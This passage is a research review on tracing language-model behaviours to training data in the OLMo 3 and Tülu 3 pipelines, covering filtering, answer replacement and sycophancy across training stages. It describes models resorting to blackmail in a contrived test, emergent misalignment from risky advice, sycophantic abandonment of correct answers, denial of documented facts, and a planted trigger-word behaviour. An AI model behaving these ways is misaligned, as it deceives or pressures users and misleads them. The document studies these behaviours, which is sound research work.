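A forecast can be right even if the pairs it is based on are not the main cause of the change. The chosen answers about sensitive topics contained more links, and DPO made the model produce more links. Yet most of the increase remained after the team removed pairs with links in their chosen answers. Other pairs may have taught the model to write longer, more authoritative-looking answers, and the model may have added the links on its own. Attributing the increase to the removed pairs requires showing that it shrinks without them, in addition to the match between the data and the later change that made the forecast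 correct.

Ai2 (2026) welcomed the results as evidence that open releases are valuable. It said the researchers traced part of the safety regression to individual Dolci pairs, which they could do because the chosen and rejected answers were public. Leon Bergen, one of the paper's main authors, told Ai2 that the team could change one component of the pipeline and measure the effect against the official OLMo checkpoints.

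The claim about individual pairs needs some qualification because the retraining runs removed thousands of pairs at a time and measured their combined effect. Researchers can still read each pair and see what it rewards. Ai2 also describes the fan-fiction habit as a change in OLMo, but the paper measured it in Llama 3.1 8B trained on Dolci.

Earlier training can also contribute to a change that appears during DPO. After the fan-fiction repairs failed, the team searched OLMo's SFT data and found a substantially larger cluster of similar examples, so the preference pairs may have amplified a habit the model had already learned during SFT. Filtering the SFT data might not be enough either. Rosser and Lee report in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* that targeted filtering often had very little effect on the broad behaviors they studied in OLMo's SFT stage.

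## Does removing the top-ranked supervised examples remove the behavior?

For most of the behaviors tested so far in OLMo 3, removing the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) examples that seem most responsible makes little difference. Rosser and Lee ranked the SFT examples behind seven behaviors, removed up to a quarter of the data, and retrained the model. Refusal became clearly less common, but the other six behaviors mostly persisted, and targeted removal generally did no better than random removal. Goodfire had removed 8 percent of the preference pairs in OLMo 2 and cut harmful compliance by 63 percent, so the failure on SFT data needs an explanation.

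### A small substitute for the SFT stage

Repeating the full SFT stage for every test would have taken too much compute, so Rosser and Lee built a smaller version. They started from the mid-trained OLMo 3 7B and trained a rank-64 LoRA on 1 percent of the SFT data for the Think models. The sample had about 25,000 examples of at most 8,192 tokens each, in roughly the same proportions as the full set.

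They then looked for behaviors that distinguished the fine-tuned model from the mid-trained one, and settled on seven:

- using bold text and other structured formatting
- presenting both sides of an issue
- referring to ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- giving politically liberal answers
- giving answers that favor the Chinese government's positions
- telling users that their feelings are valid
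- refusing potentially harmful requests and redirecting the user

For each behavior they wrote 100 questions and a scoring rubric, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 applied to the models' answers.

Four kinds of method ranked the training examples. EK-FAC estimated influence from gradients and took about two hours on eight H200 GPUs. A probe scored each example along a direction learned from answers that OLMo 3 32B had written to show or avoid the behavior. An activation method measured how fine-tuning had changed the model's activations on prompts that bring out the behavior, then looked for training examples on which they had changed in a similar direction. A judge, Gemini 3 Flash, read every example and scored it from −5 to 5.

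For each ranking, the researchers removed the top 10 percent of the examples, and in a second round the top 25 percent. They retrained from the mid-trained model each time and compared the result with a run in which the same number of examples had been removed at random.

### Six habits that persisted

Removing the top-ranked 10 percent of examples reduced refusal more than removing a random 10 percent did, but this was not true of the other behaviors. Targeted removal still had little effect on those at 25 percent. Removing the examples the probe ranked highest did appear to reduce references to ethical frameworks, but that retrained model had hardly become an assistant, since it scored like the mid-trained model on the other behaviors too.

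Removal failed most clearly for the phrase "your feelings are valid". Only about 0.2 percent of the examples, around 50 of 25,000, combine "valid" with a word such as "feelings" or "concern". Each 10 percent removal deleted 2,500 examples, enough to include all 50, yet the model validated users' feelings as often as before. Deleting the 50 examples by keyword would be a useful further test because it would rule out that the rankings left them out.

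Rosser and Lee also tried editing training examples instead of removing them. They stripped out the bold markup and retrained, but the share of answers with bold text did not fall.

Removing progressively more data in the order of the judge's ranking weakened one behavior, presenting both sides, but removing data at random weakened it just as much. The amount of training therefore seems to have mattered more than which examples the model saw.

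The judge may have failed partly because of its prompt. The prompt's instructions were to look for indirect signs of influence, such as deference to the user, hedging and uncritical reasoning, and only the description of the behavior changed between targets. Those signs have little to do with bold text. The prompt can't explain the whole result, however, because the probe and EK-FAC didn't use it and also failed.

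### A planted behavior was easy to remove

Rosser and Lee ran a control with a known cause to check that their methods could work. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which are known to produce emergent misalignment, with 6,000 ordinary conversations. They then used each method to choose 6,000 examples to remove. GPT-4o judged the retrained models' answers to eight questions, with 100 answers per question.

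| Examples removed | Risky advice left in the data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 | 18.7% |
| Random half | 2,981 | 13.9% |
| Top half by EK-FAC | 1,751 | 12.2% |
| Top half by activation differences | 1,942 | 6.1% |
| Top half by probe | 1,417 | 2.7% |
| Top half by judge | 163 | 0% |
| All the risky advice, by label | 0 | 0% |

The judge removed nearly all of the risky advice and eliminated the misalignment. The probe left almost a quarter of the risky advice but still removed most of the misalignment. EK-FAC improved on random removal by only 1.8 percentage points, which is roughly one standard error with about 800 answers per model, before counting variation between training runs.

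The activation method left more risky advice in the data than EK-FAC did, but the resulting model was misaligned half as often. Misalignment evidently depends on which examples remain as well as how many. Paulo and colleagues reached the same conclusion with bad career advice, although in their experiment EK-FAC was the method that picked out the most influential examples.

The control shows that a judge and a probe can find a distinct source of bad data when it makes up half of the mixture, but not that they can find the causes of a habit that isn't tied to any particular source. Removing half of the data is also a far larger change than removing 10 or 25 percent.

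### Why refusal responded

Refusal depended on a specific part of the training data. Rosser and Lee trained the mid-trained model on coding problems alone, and separately on reasoning and science problems alone. Refusal did not increase in either run. The other six behaviors still appeared, though bold text and validation of feelings were weaker than after training on the full sample.

They then tested whether the suspected examples were sufficient to restore refusal. They trained a model on the coding data plus the quarter of the sample that the judge or the probe had ranked highest for refusal. Refusal returned and was higher than in the model trained without the top 10 percent. Together with the removal result, this is good evidence that the ranked set contains examples that teach refusal. A run with a random quarter added would show how much the ranking contributed, since a random quarter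 also contains some refusals.

The Tülu 3 developers had already run a related experiment at full scale. They knew which datasets concerned safety, so they needed no attribution method. The safety datasets combine direct harmful requests, disguised ones and harmless ones, taken from real conversations, human annotators and language models. They also include requests that a model should decline for other reasons, for example because the question is incomplete, has no determinate answer, or treats the model as a person. *Tülu 3* gives the scores of 8B SFT models trained without one part of the mixture at a time:

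| SFT data | Safety score | Average over 12 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 93.1 | 60.1 |
| Without safety data | 74.7 | 58.0 |
| Without mathematics data | 93.5 | 58.2 |
| Without persona-based data | 93.9 | 58.6 |
| Without WildChat | 95.2 | 58.9 |

The safety score fell only in the run without the safety data. The mathematics data make up a much larger share of the mixture, so the run without them is a rough control for training on fewer examples. Most other skills stayed about the same without the safety data, and the drop in the safety score accounts for about three quarters of the drop in the average. Lambert and colleagues therefore call the safety data "generally orthogonal" to the rest.

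The model scored 74.7 on the safety tests even when trained without the safety data. Two other open models fine-tuned from Llama 3 or 3.1 scored 43.5 and 47.8 on the same tests, so something in the rest of the Tülu 3 mixture probably encourages refusal too. WildChat is a plausible source because it contains GPT-4's answers to real users, some of which are likely to be refusals. Removing WildChat from the full mixture raised the safety score slightly, but the safety data could have hidden WildChat's contribution. Removing both datasets would test whether WildChat encourages refusal.

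The safety score is also a limited measure of refusal in general. Ai2 deleted about 1 percent of the WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak training data because the prompts overlapped with its safety tests, but the remaining examples may still resemble the tests. If they do, the score would overstate how much the safety data matter for unfamiliar requests.

Luo and colleagues probably had less success in removing refusal because they deleted a smaller share of the data. They trained OLMo 2 7B on 64,000 SFT examples and deleted the 1,600 (2.5 percent) that EK-FAC ranked highest for refusal. If their sample had the same share of safety data as Tülu 3, it contained about 7,600 safety examples, and nearly 6,000 would have remained even if every deleted example had been one of them. Rosser and Lee's smallest removal took out four times as large a share of the dataset.

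The number of examples deleted may matter less for abstention on unanswerable questions. Luo and colleagues deleted 800, 1,600 or 3,200 examples in different runs and found no consistent trend. Some deletions strengthened abstention when they should have weakened it.

### A spread-out signal or a ready-made assistant?

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations for the habits that persisted. One is that SFT does teach them, but through a weak signal spread over nearly all the data. For example, every coding answer might make the model slightly more inclined to weigh both sides. Removing a tenth of the examples would then remove only about a tenth of the signal, no matter which examples were removed.

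The other explanation is that the model already has an assistant character, or several, before SFT begins. Training on any kind of assistant data makes the model adopt such a character, along with its habits. On this view, SFT mainly determines how consistently the model behaves like an assistant.

OLMo 3 could plausibly have learned to act as an assistant during mid-training, because the 100 billion tokens used there include instructions, reasoning traces and data from Tülu 3, which Ai2 also reused in the SFT set. Either explanation could account for why the habits persisted after coding-only training, so the researchers ran further tests on the mid-trained model itself.

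That model often fails to answer a question. One test started the model's reasoning with the word "Okay" to help it answer, and a separate test counted only the answers that a second judge rated as usable. Under these conditions, the gap between the two models narrowed, and for some behaviors it closed. If SFT had created the habits, they should have remained rare.

| Behavior | After coding-only training | Mid-trained model with this help | Removing top-ranked examples |
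|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | no increase | gap remains | clear reduction |
| Validating feelings | weaker increase | gap remains | little effect |
| Bold text | weaker increase | gap remains | little effect |
| The other four | increase | gap mostly closes | little effect |

In another test, Rosser and Lee took answers from Ai2's released SFT model, cut each one off just before the behavior appeared, and had both models continue. The mid-trained model produced most of the behaviors. The exceptions were refusal and validating feelings, which they conclude SFT did teach.

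This test is weak because the released model wrote the opening of each answer. An opening that already weighs one side of an issue leads naturally to the other side, and the mid-trained model might rarely write such an opening by itself. The "Okay" test gives the model far less help, so it is better evidence that the mid-trained model already had these habits.

If mid-training creates the assistant character, a model without mid-training should be more sensitive to its SFT data. Rosser and Lee therefore repeated some experiments on the OLMo 3 checkpoint from before mid-training. That model gave usable answers only 0.6 percent of the time, and starting its reasoning with "Okay" did not help. It needed four times as much fine-tuning to become a coherent assistant.

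The results mostly went in the predicted direction. Coding-only training reproduced the habits less fully than it had in the mid-trained model. The coding problems were of the same kind in both cases, so a signal in the data alone doesn't easily explain the difference. Filtering also worked somewhat better, especially when the researchers removed 10 percent of the data to reduce the habit of validating feelings.

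But the model without mid-training developed mostly the same behaviors after training on the full sample, and filtering still removed less of them than the researchers had expected. Mid-training therefore can't be the only source. Pretraining may have supplied parts of an assistant character, the SFT data may contain a signal spread across many examples, or both.

Validating feelings doesn't fit either explanation well. The mid-trained model did not continue answers this way, so the behavior seems to come from SFT, yet removing a quarter of the data did not remove it. The model may learn a warm, reassuring tone from many examples that don't use the phrase, and may have already learned in pretraining what a reassuring person says. A keyword search or a judge with a narrow rubric would miss most of those examples.

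### Replacing answers works better than deleting examples

The failure of filtering matters because SFT can determine much of a model's safety behavior. In Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), two Gemini models with only pretraining and SFT scored similarly to the production versions, including on refusals of harmful and harmless requests. This result may not apply to OLMo, where DPO noticeably weakened refusal.

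*Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026), from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, examines three unwanted traits in Gemini. The model sometimes expresses negative emotion when users repeatedly tell it that it is wrong, doubts that the year is 2026, or resorts to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. The team trained the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo 3 and varied only which model had written the answers. Date confusion and blackmail were much more common with answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro than with the answers in OLMo's own SFT data. Negative emotion depended little on which model had written the answers.

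For the date confusion, the team then selected the 734 prompts where either model's answer mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with OLMo's removed the confusion, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. The same happened for blackmail when the team tested 540 prompts that led to role-play. Changing the answers in the targeted examples was therefore an effective way to remove each behavior, even though the behavior did not depend on those examples being in the training data.

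Google DeepMind concludes from this that most attribution methods don't suit behaviors that any sufficiently large part of the data can produce. These methods estimate the effect of removing a small amount of data, so they suit behaviors that need a few particular examples.

For abstention, too, Luo and colleagues found that replacing answers worked better than deleting examples. After ordinary training, OLMo 2 7B declined to answer 47 percent of unanswerable questions. Replacing 1,600 random answers with statements that the model couldn't answer raised this to 50 percent, while replacing answers at either end of the EK-FAC ranking raised it to 60 or 63 percent. Replacing more answers generally had a larger effect. The ranking was therefore useful for choosing which answers to replace, although deleting the same examples had no consistent effect.

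Experiments with openly available models more directly support the idea that the signal is spread across many examples. In *Open distillation of hereditary traits* (2026), Conmy had a teacher model answer 20,000 prompts sampled to match OLMo 3's SFT data, then fine-tuned a student from another model family on the answers. One teacher, Qwen3.5-9B, often denies documented facts about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square crackdown. A classifier found only four examples about sensitive Chinese topics in the set. When trained without these four, the student still denied about 35 percent of the facts, compared with about 1 percent before any fine-tuning and 44 percent for the teacher.

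The student, Llama 3.2 3B, rarely showed the behavior before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning probably did not just bring out an existing habit. Answers on ordinary subjects must have taught it the behavior. Conmy mentions later work suggesting that general political content may be responsible. If so, a broader filter might find that content. Adding 660 prompts about China with answers from a more honest model lowered the rate of the behavior to roughly 5 percent.

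Deleting examples also failed to remove blackmail. Conmy trained an Nvidia chat model on answers from a Gemma model that almost always chose blackmail in the test scenario. The trained model chose blackmail 25.8 percent of the time. Deleting the 844 role-play prompts left the rate at 26.2 percent, while replacing their answers with a better-behaved model's lowered it to 8.7 percent. However, a Qwen model trained on answers from the same Gemma model picked up almost none of this behavior.

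A student might also inherit a trait because it learns to identify itself as the teacher. Conmy tested this with a Gemma model that expresses unusually strong negative emotion. He removed every answer that mentioned Gemma, Google or related names. The resulting student no longer identified itself as Gemma but expressed just as much negative emotion.

Subliminal learning can't explain the OLMo results. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from data with no visible connection to it, such as a preference for owls from sequences of numbers. Anthropic found that this happens only when the teacher and student share a base model. According to Google DeepMind, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 wrote the answers in OLMo 3's SFT data, and neither shares a base model with OLMo. Any signal spread across the data must therefore be in the content or style of the text.

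A commenter on Rosser and Lee's post suggested a way to combine the two explanations. Many examples may contain small cues that make one existing character more likely, along with that character's other habits. Removing the obvious examples would leave most of the cues. One of the researchers suspected that subtle meaning was responsible, and that an expert might notice a slight slant in every example. If so, better judges could eventually make filtering work.

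### How far the OLMo 3 result extends

The small substitute gave usable answers in the role of an assistant only 49 percent of the time, compared with 14.5 percent for the mid-trained model and 98 percent for Ai2's released SFT model. It learned the format much better than the role, with 97.6 percent of its answers containing a single, properly closed section of reasoning.

Because so many answers are unusable, a change in general competence can hide a change in the behavior. Suppose a habit appears in 60 percent of usable answers and in none of the unusable ones. If 49 percent of answers are usable, the measured rate is 29 percent. If filtering reduced the habit to 50 percent of usable answers but raised the usable share to 59 percent, the measured rate would still be about 29 percent. A change in competence can also look like a change in the behavior, as the probe's apparent success with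 ethical frameworks showed. Rosser and Lee note that models with lower behavior scores often scored lower as assistants too.

The tests were also too small to detect modest effects. With 100 answers per model, a rate near 50 percent has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so a difference of less than about 14 points between two models could be due to chance. Retraining took most of the project's time and money, which limited the number of runs.

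A larger run might teach habits that this one only brought out. The full SFT set is about a hundred times the size of the sample, so it would contain around 5,000 examples with the wording about valid feelings, instead of 50. Ai2 also updated all the weights instead of using LoRA. Filtering could therefore matter more in Ai2's run, or it could matter less if the extra data make the remaining examples even more redundant.

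The result for bold text is the most disputed. A reader who tried a quick replication with Claude reported that removing bold marks did reduce bold answers when applied to the right data. The reader thought the original test covered only the coding examples, although the post describes removing the marks from the training data generally. The replication also found bold text in 69 percent of the mid-trained model's answers when the prompts used the chat format, compared with 29 percent in the original experiment. The reader cautioned that different questions could explain the difference and that the replication might contain subtle errors.

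## At which training stage does sycophancy appear?

Researchers most often blame preference training for sycophancy. People tend to like answers that agree with them, so a model trained on their choices should learn to agree. Sharma and colleagues (2024) supported the first step of this argument when they found that people, and preference models trained on their choices, often favor well-written sycophantic answers. But *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) notes that many later papers repeated the explanation without checking how sycophantic the models were before preference training.

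The explanation also fits Ai2's pipelines only indirectly, because language models, not people, produced nearly all of their preference data. The released checkpoints show no single stage at which sycophancy appears. For example, models start validating users' feelings mostly during SFT, but during DPO, OLMo 3 becomes more than twice as likely to abandon a correct answer when a user calls it wrong.

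### Three benchmarks at every checkpoint

Yang and colleagues tested OLMo 3 7B Instruct, Tülu 3 8B and SmolLM3, a model from Hugging Face with 3 billion weights and a similarly open recipe. They ran three benchmarks on the checkpoints from each stage:

- SycEval asks mathematical and medical questions and pushes the model toward a wrong answer. The score is the share of pushbacks that turn a correct answer into an incorrect one.
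- A set of opinion questions by Perez and colleagues describes a user's background and views, then asks the model to choose between two positions. The score is the share of answers that side with the user, so 50 percent is neutral.
- ELEPHANT contains requests for personal advice, posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and statements that rest on questionable assumptions. A judge model checks whether the answer validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's framing.

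| Benchmark | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
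| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

In every row, the SFT model's score was at least 92 percent of the preference-trained model's. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Yang and colleagues conclude that it plays a secondary and inconsistent role.

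The effect looks more consistent for OLMo 3 alone. DPO made the model slightly more sycophantic on every benchmark, which accounts for three of the four increases.

The 92 percent figure also overstates how close the SFT models are to the later ones, because a model that ignored the user's views would still score about 50 percent on the opinion questions. If we count only the part of each score above 50 percent, then after SFT, Tülu 3 had 83 percent of its post-DPO sycophancy and OLMo 3 had only 68 percent of its final level.

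A high sycophancy score after SFT doesn't show that SFT caused the behavior. The base models already gave in to most of SycEval's pushback, and SFT made OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 give in less often. In SmolLM3, mid-training lowered the rate to 24.5 percent, and SFT raised it again to 53.4 percent. But SmolLM3's agreement with users' opinions had already risen to 96.1 percent during mid-training.

ELEPHANT gives the best evidence that SFT teaches sycophancy, with increases of 27 to 35 points. OLMo 3 validated the feelings of 84 percent of advice seekers after SFT, up from 47 percent for the base model. People who answered the same questions did so 19 percent of the time. OLMo 3's increase agrees with Rosser and Lee's conclusion that the model learned to validate feelings during SFT. The base scores are rough, because a judge accepted only 15 to 48 percent of the base models' answers as coherent and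 relevant.

The ELEPHANT averages also leave out some large changes during DPO, because they combine only four of the benchmark's seven measures. On the Reddit posts, the share of answers that avoided direct guidance rose by 18 points in OLMo 3 and about 16 in Tülu 3, and the share that accepted the poster's framing fell by 17 points in OLMo 3.

### Which datasets resemble sycophancy

To look for the source of the behavior, Yang and colleagues built a probe from 450 of the opinion questions. They ran each question through the final model twice, once followed by the letter of the answer that agrees with the user and once by the other letter. They used the average difference between the activations at the two letters as a sycophancy direction.

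They then tested whether the direction affects behavior by adding it to or subtracting it from the model's activations while the model answered 20 prompts that invited flattery or agreement with a false belief. Finally, they sampled up to 400 examples from most post-training datasets and scored each answer by projecting its average activations onto the direction. A score of zero matches the average for the sampled training data, including pretraining text.

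| | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average projection of SFT answers | 0.025 | 0.052 | 0.014 |
| Average projection of chosen answers in preference data | 0.025 | 0.066 | 0.001 |
| SFT examples seen per preference pair | 43 | 17 | 7 |
| Change in judged sycophancy (0–100) after adding the direction | +26.5 | +0.8 | +20.2 |
| Change after subtracting it | −6.2 | −11.0 | −5.2 |

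SFT and preference answers had similar average projections, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples. In all three pipelines, the four datasets with the highest projections were also SFT sets. Yang and colleagues therefore argue that most exposure to sycophantic data probably happens during SFT, though they caution that a high projection doesn't prove a dataset caused the behavior.

The top-ranked datasets support that caution. In OLMo 3, the two highest were grade-school mathematics problems and Python exercises that Ai2 generated from invented personas. A typical example from Tülu 3's top dataset is a word problem about how much Mr. Johnson will spend on pool tickets and snacks for himself and his three children. The answer works out the total, and the problem contains no opinion to agree with and nobody to flatter. CoCoNot, which teaches the model when to decline a request,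 ranked fourth in Tülu 3. Yang and colleagues observe that high-scoring examples often contain named people and cheerful words such as "glad" and "fun". The direction may measure this tone instead of sycophancy.

For Tülu 3, the dataset ranking also depends heavily on which checkpoint supplies the direction and the activations. Rankings from the base and final models had a correlation of only 0.18, compared with 0.91 for OLMo 3.

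Adding the direction to OLMo 3 raised sycophancy by only 0.8 points, with a standard error of 3.4. Subtracting it did reduce sycophancy, so the direction has some connection with the behavior. The weak result partly reflects the choice of layer. Yang and colleagues chose layer 13 because steering there had the largest combined effect on multiple-choice answers, but nearly all of that effect was downward. At layer 15, adding the direction raised judged sycophancy by 7.2 points, still far less than in the other two models. The dataset scores for OLMo 3 use layer 13.

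Comparing average projections also isn't well suited to DPO, which trains on the difference between two answers. In all three pipelines, chosen answers projected further along the direction than rejected ones, by 0.020 to 0.025 on average, so the preference data did favor whatever the direction measures. Counting examples can't show which stage had more effect, because an SFT example and a preference pair change the weights by different amounts. Retraining without the persona datasets, and separately without the preference pairs that have the largest differences, would test this directly.

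Human preferences could also have influenced the SFT data indirectly, because large models that had gone through preference training wrote much of it. Yang and colleagues did a preliminary check on about 1,000 pairs of Reddit replies written and ranked by people. The more popular reply projected further along the sycophancy direction in only 52 to 53 percent of pairs. This suggests that people prefer what the direction measures only slightly, if at all, although Reddit votes may not reflect what people want from an assistant.

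### Why another study blames DPO

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, reached a different conclusion about the same OLMo 3 checkpoints. They measured how often the model gave up a correct answer to a factual question after a user objected. The rate was 12.5 percent after SFT, 31.6 percent after DPO and 33.0 percent after RLVR. SycEval measures a similar behavior, but there the DPO stage raised the rate by only 3.3 points. The two tests differ in several ways:

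| | SycEval | Test by Blank and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 500 school mathematics problems and 500 medical questions, with free-text answers | 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU |
| Questions that count | those the checkpoint itself answers correctly at first | the same 1,000 for every model, all easy enough for 49 models to answer correctly |
| Pushback | argues for a particular wrong answer, sometimes with an invented citation | calls the answer wrong or asks "Are you sure?", without suggesting another |
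| Timing | half before the model answers, half after | always after |
| Giving in | a judge model finds the new answer incorrect | the model switches to a wrong option |

The type of pushback probably matters most. Blank and colleagues also tested six objections that named a specific wrong option, and OLMo 3 gave in to them 97.5 percent of the time after SFT and 96.7 percent after DPO. The rate after SFT was already so high that DPO had almost no room to raise it, so a study that used only these objections would have concluded that DPO has no effect on sycophancy.

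All of SycEval's pushback names a wrong answer, so it could have the same problem. Its separate results for medicine and mathematics fit this explanation. On medical questions, OLMo 3 gave in 86.7 percent of the time after SFT and 82.2 percent after DPO. On mathematics problems, where there was more room for an increase, the rate rose from 46.9 to 53.5 percent. But this 6.6-point increase is still much smaller than the 19-point increase in the other test, so limited room can't be the whole explanation.

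The timing of the false claim may explain part of the remaining gap. In half of SycEval's trials, the claim comes before the question, when the model has not yet given an answer. These trials measure whether the model accepts a misleading hint. If DPO mainly made OLMo 3 worse at standing by its answers, including these trials would make the measured effect smaller.

The choice of questions could also affect the measured rate of sycophancy. SycEval uses the questions each checkpoint answers correctly, so the set changes from stage to stage. A checkpoint that gets more hard questions right may also have lower confidence in those answers and change them more easily. Blank and colleagues avoided this problem by using only questions that every model got right, about 7 percent of the MMLU test set. Their rates therefore describe easy questions and may be lower than on harder ones.

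Small changes in wording had large effects. Across the 11 objections that named no alternative, the SFT model's rate ranged from 0 to 65 percent. DPO raised the rate for ten of them, so the increase didn't depend on one unusual phrase. The average of 31.6 percent still depends on which objections the researchers included.

Despite their opposite conclusions, both studies found that DPO made OLMo 3 give in more often and Tülu 3 less often. Tülu 3's rate fell from 50.9 to 45.1 percent on SycEval and from 11.4 to 7.0 percent in the test by Blank and colleagues. When the objection named a wrong option, the rate fell from 71.4 to 61.2 percent.

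Preference training therefore doesn't always make models give in more often, and the effect seems to depend on how developers build the preference pairs. GPT-4o graded most of Tülu 3's pairs, while about half of OLMo 3's came from delta learning. Blank and colleagues identify delta learning as the main source of OLMo 3's increase.

The same DPO stage can also affect different kinds of sycophancy in opposite ways, so a developer who measured only one kind could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the stage. Tülu 3 became better at defending correct answers, but its agreement with users' opinions rose from 84.8 to 92.0 percent, mostly because of philosophy questions. Neither of these studies tested for the extra praise for physics questions that Goodfire found after DPO on Dolci, which is another separate habit.

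### The increase during reinforcement learning

OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions increased most during the reinforcement-learning stage (RLVR). That stage added 11.7 points, compared with 8.0 from SFT and 2.2 from DPO. On political questions alone, RLVR raised the rate from 75.2 to 93.0 percent. Tülu 3's rate rose by only 1.5 points in the same stage.

Yang and colleagues discarded answers without a clear position, but this filter can't explain the increase, because the number of remaining answers hardly changed between OLMo 3's checkpoints. One possible cause is that OLMo 3's reinforcement learning included general chat, unlike Tülu 3's. Rewards for open-ended chat could favor answers that please the user.

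It's also possible that reinforcement learning only made the model more consistent. Yang and colleagues sampled three answers to each question. If the DPO model already favored the user's side on most questions, choosing that side more reliably would raise the score even if the model hadn't learned anything new about agreeing with users. Comparing each checkpoint's most probable answers would help separate these explanations.

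Tracing the increase to training examples is difficult because the model writes its own answers during this stage, and Ai2 doesn't release them. Yang and colleagues therefore had no answers to project onto their sycophancy direction.

Saving every answer would solve only part of the problem. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Snapshot of Influence* that each answer changes the model's weights, which then affect the answers it samples later. An early answer that agrees with the user could make similar answers more common, and these could be rewarded too. Standard attribution methods assume a fixed dataset, so they miss the effect on later answers, and the errors may compound over many rounds.

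Hu and colleagues avoid the problem by analyzing one round at a time. The model has already produced its answers for that round, so they form a fixed dataset, and the method applies TracIn to the round's updates. To trace sycophancy, one could use the log-probability of a reply that sides with the user as the target measurement. The scores would show which answers made that reply more likely during the round, but not where those answers came from. Hu and colleagues tested the method mainly on small games and simulated control tasks. They also used it to filter training data, including for a language model, which made learning faster. Shu and colleagues used a similar filter to improve reasoning, not to explain a behavior.

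Another option is to score the prompts, which developers do release. *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025) derives a TracIn-style score for each prompt by treating a whole pass through the prompts as one large step with fixed weights. This could show which kinds of prompts push a model toward agreement. But the weights change during a real pass, and a prompt's effect can vary with which answers the model samples and which of them earn a reward.

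Experiments with a planted behavior suggest that attribution scores for reinforcement learning can be misleading. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to respond to the made-up word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". A short round of SFT on ten examples introduced the link. During the first 200 of 1,000 reinforcement-learning steps, about half of the sampled answers could earn a bonus reward by containing "QZXBT". A good attribution method should give the highest scores to the answers that earned the bonus.

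Around 40 percent of the gradient methods' top-ranked answers had received the bonus, compared with 9 percent by chance. But ranking the training steps by the size of their gradients, without using the planted behavior at all, worked about as well. The training algorithm compares the rewards of several answers to the same prompt, and the model learns nothing from them when the rewards are all equal. The bonus made the rewards unequal, so it led to larger gradients whatever behavior it encouraged.

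Nautiyal then scored individual answers newly sampled from a saved checkpoint to test whether the method ranked those with the planted word above other answers to the same prompt. After a correction for each answer's probability under the model, the results varied between training runs and even between two sets of answers from the same checkpoint. The AUC was 0.62 for one set and 0.53, close to guessing, for the other.

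Scoring individual tokens looked more promising. In all three training runs, the gradient of the planted word pointed partly in the same direction as a target built from the word's natural occurrences in the model's answers. In a whole answer, the many unrelated tokens obscured this signal. Agreement with a user may also depend on a few words in a long reply, although it has no unique marker like "QZXBT".

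Researchers could run a coarser experiment on OLMo 3 that doesn't require scoring answers. They would repeat the reinforcement-learning stage from the DPO checkpoint twice, once without the general-chat prompts and once without the same number of random prompts. If agreement with users' opinions rose much less in the run without the chat prompts, those prompts would be a likely cause of the increase.

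## Can sycophancy be traced to particular preference pairs?

The most detailed attempt to trace sycophancy to particular preference pairs in an Ai2 pipeline failed. During DPO, the share of correct answers that OLMo 3 7B gave up under pressure rose from 12 to 32 percent, an increase that barely shows up on other benchmarks. Blank and colleagues found no group of preference pairs whose removal undid the increase. It was much easier to trace to the two models that had written the answers in the pairs.

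### The delta-learning half

Blank and colleagues repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint on each half of the preference data separately. The SFT model gave in to objections 12.5 percent of the time. Training on the 125,000 delta-learning pairs raised this rate to 38.1 percent, and training on the 125,000 judged pairs raised it to 21.1 percent. Unless noted, rates in this section cover objections that name no other answer, such as "Are you sure?".

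The same thing happened with Tülu 3 8B, which Ai2's own DPO stage had made slightly less sycophantic. Blank and colleagues kept the Tülu 3 prompts, had Qwen3-32B write new chosen answers and Qwen3-0.6B write new rejected ones, and repeated DPO. The rate rose from 11.4 percent after SFT to 27.0 percent. Training on OLMo 3's preference data instead gave 28.6 percent. The first run used Tülu 3's own prompts, so the new answers must have caused its increase.

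However, when the user named a particular wrong option, Tülu 3's rate fell from 71.4 percent after SFT to about 60 percent in both new runs, as it had in Ai2's. The delta pairs made the model more likely to abandon an answer when a user doubted it, but not more likely to accept the user's alternative.

### Sixteen pairs of teachers

If the two models that write the answers (the teachers) are the cause, changing them should change the result. Blank and colleagues had nine models from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3 families answer the delta-learning prompts. They then trained 15 new models (students), each on answers from a different pair of teachers from the same family. Including the original pair, this makes 16 datasets with the same prompts.

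The teachers were also given the sycophancy test. Qwen3-32B gave in 13.6 percent of the time and Qwen3-0.6B only 0.6 percent. The table shows half of the results, with each teacher's own rate in brackets.

| Teacher for chosen answers | Teacher for rejected answers | Student's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 38.1% |
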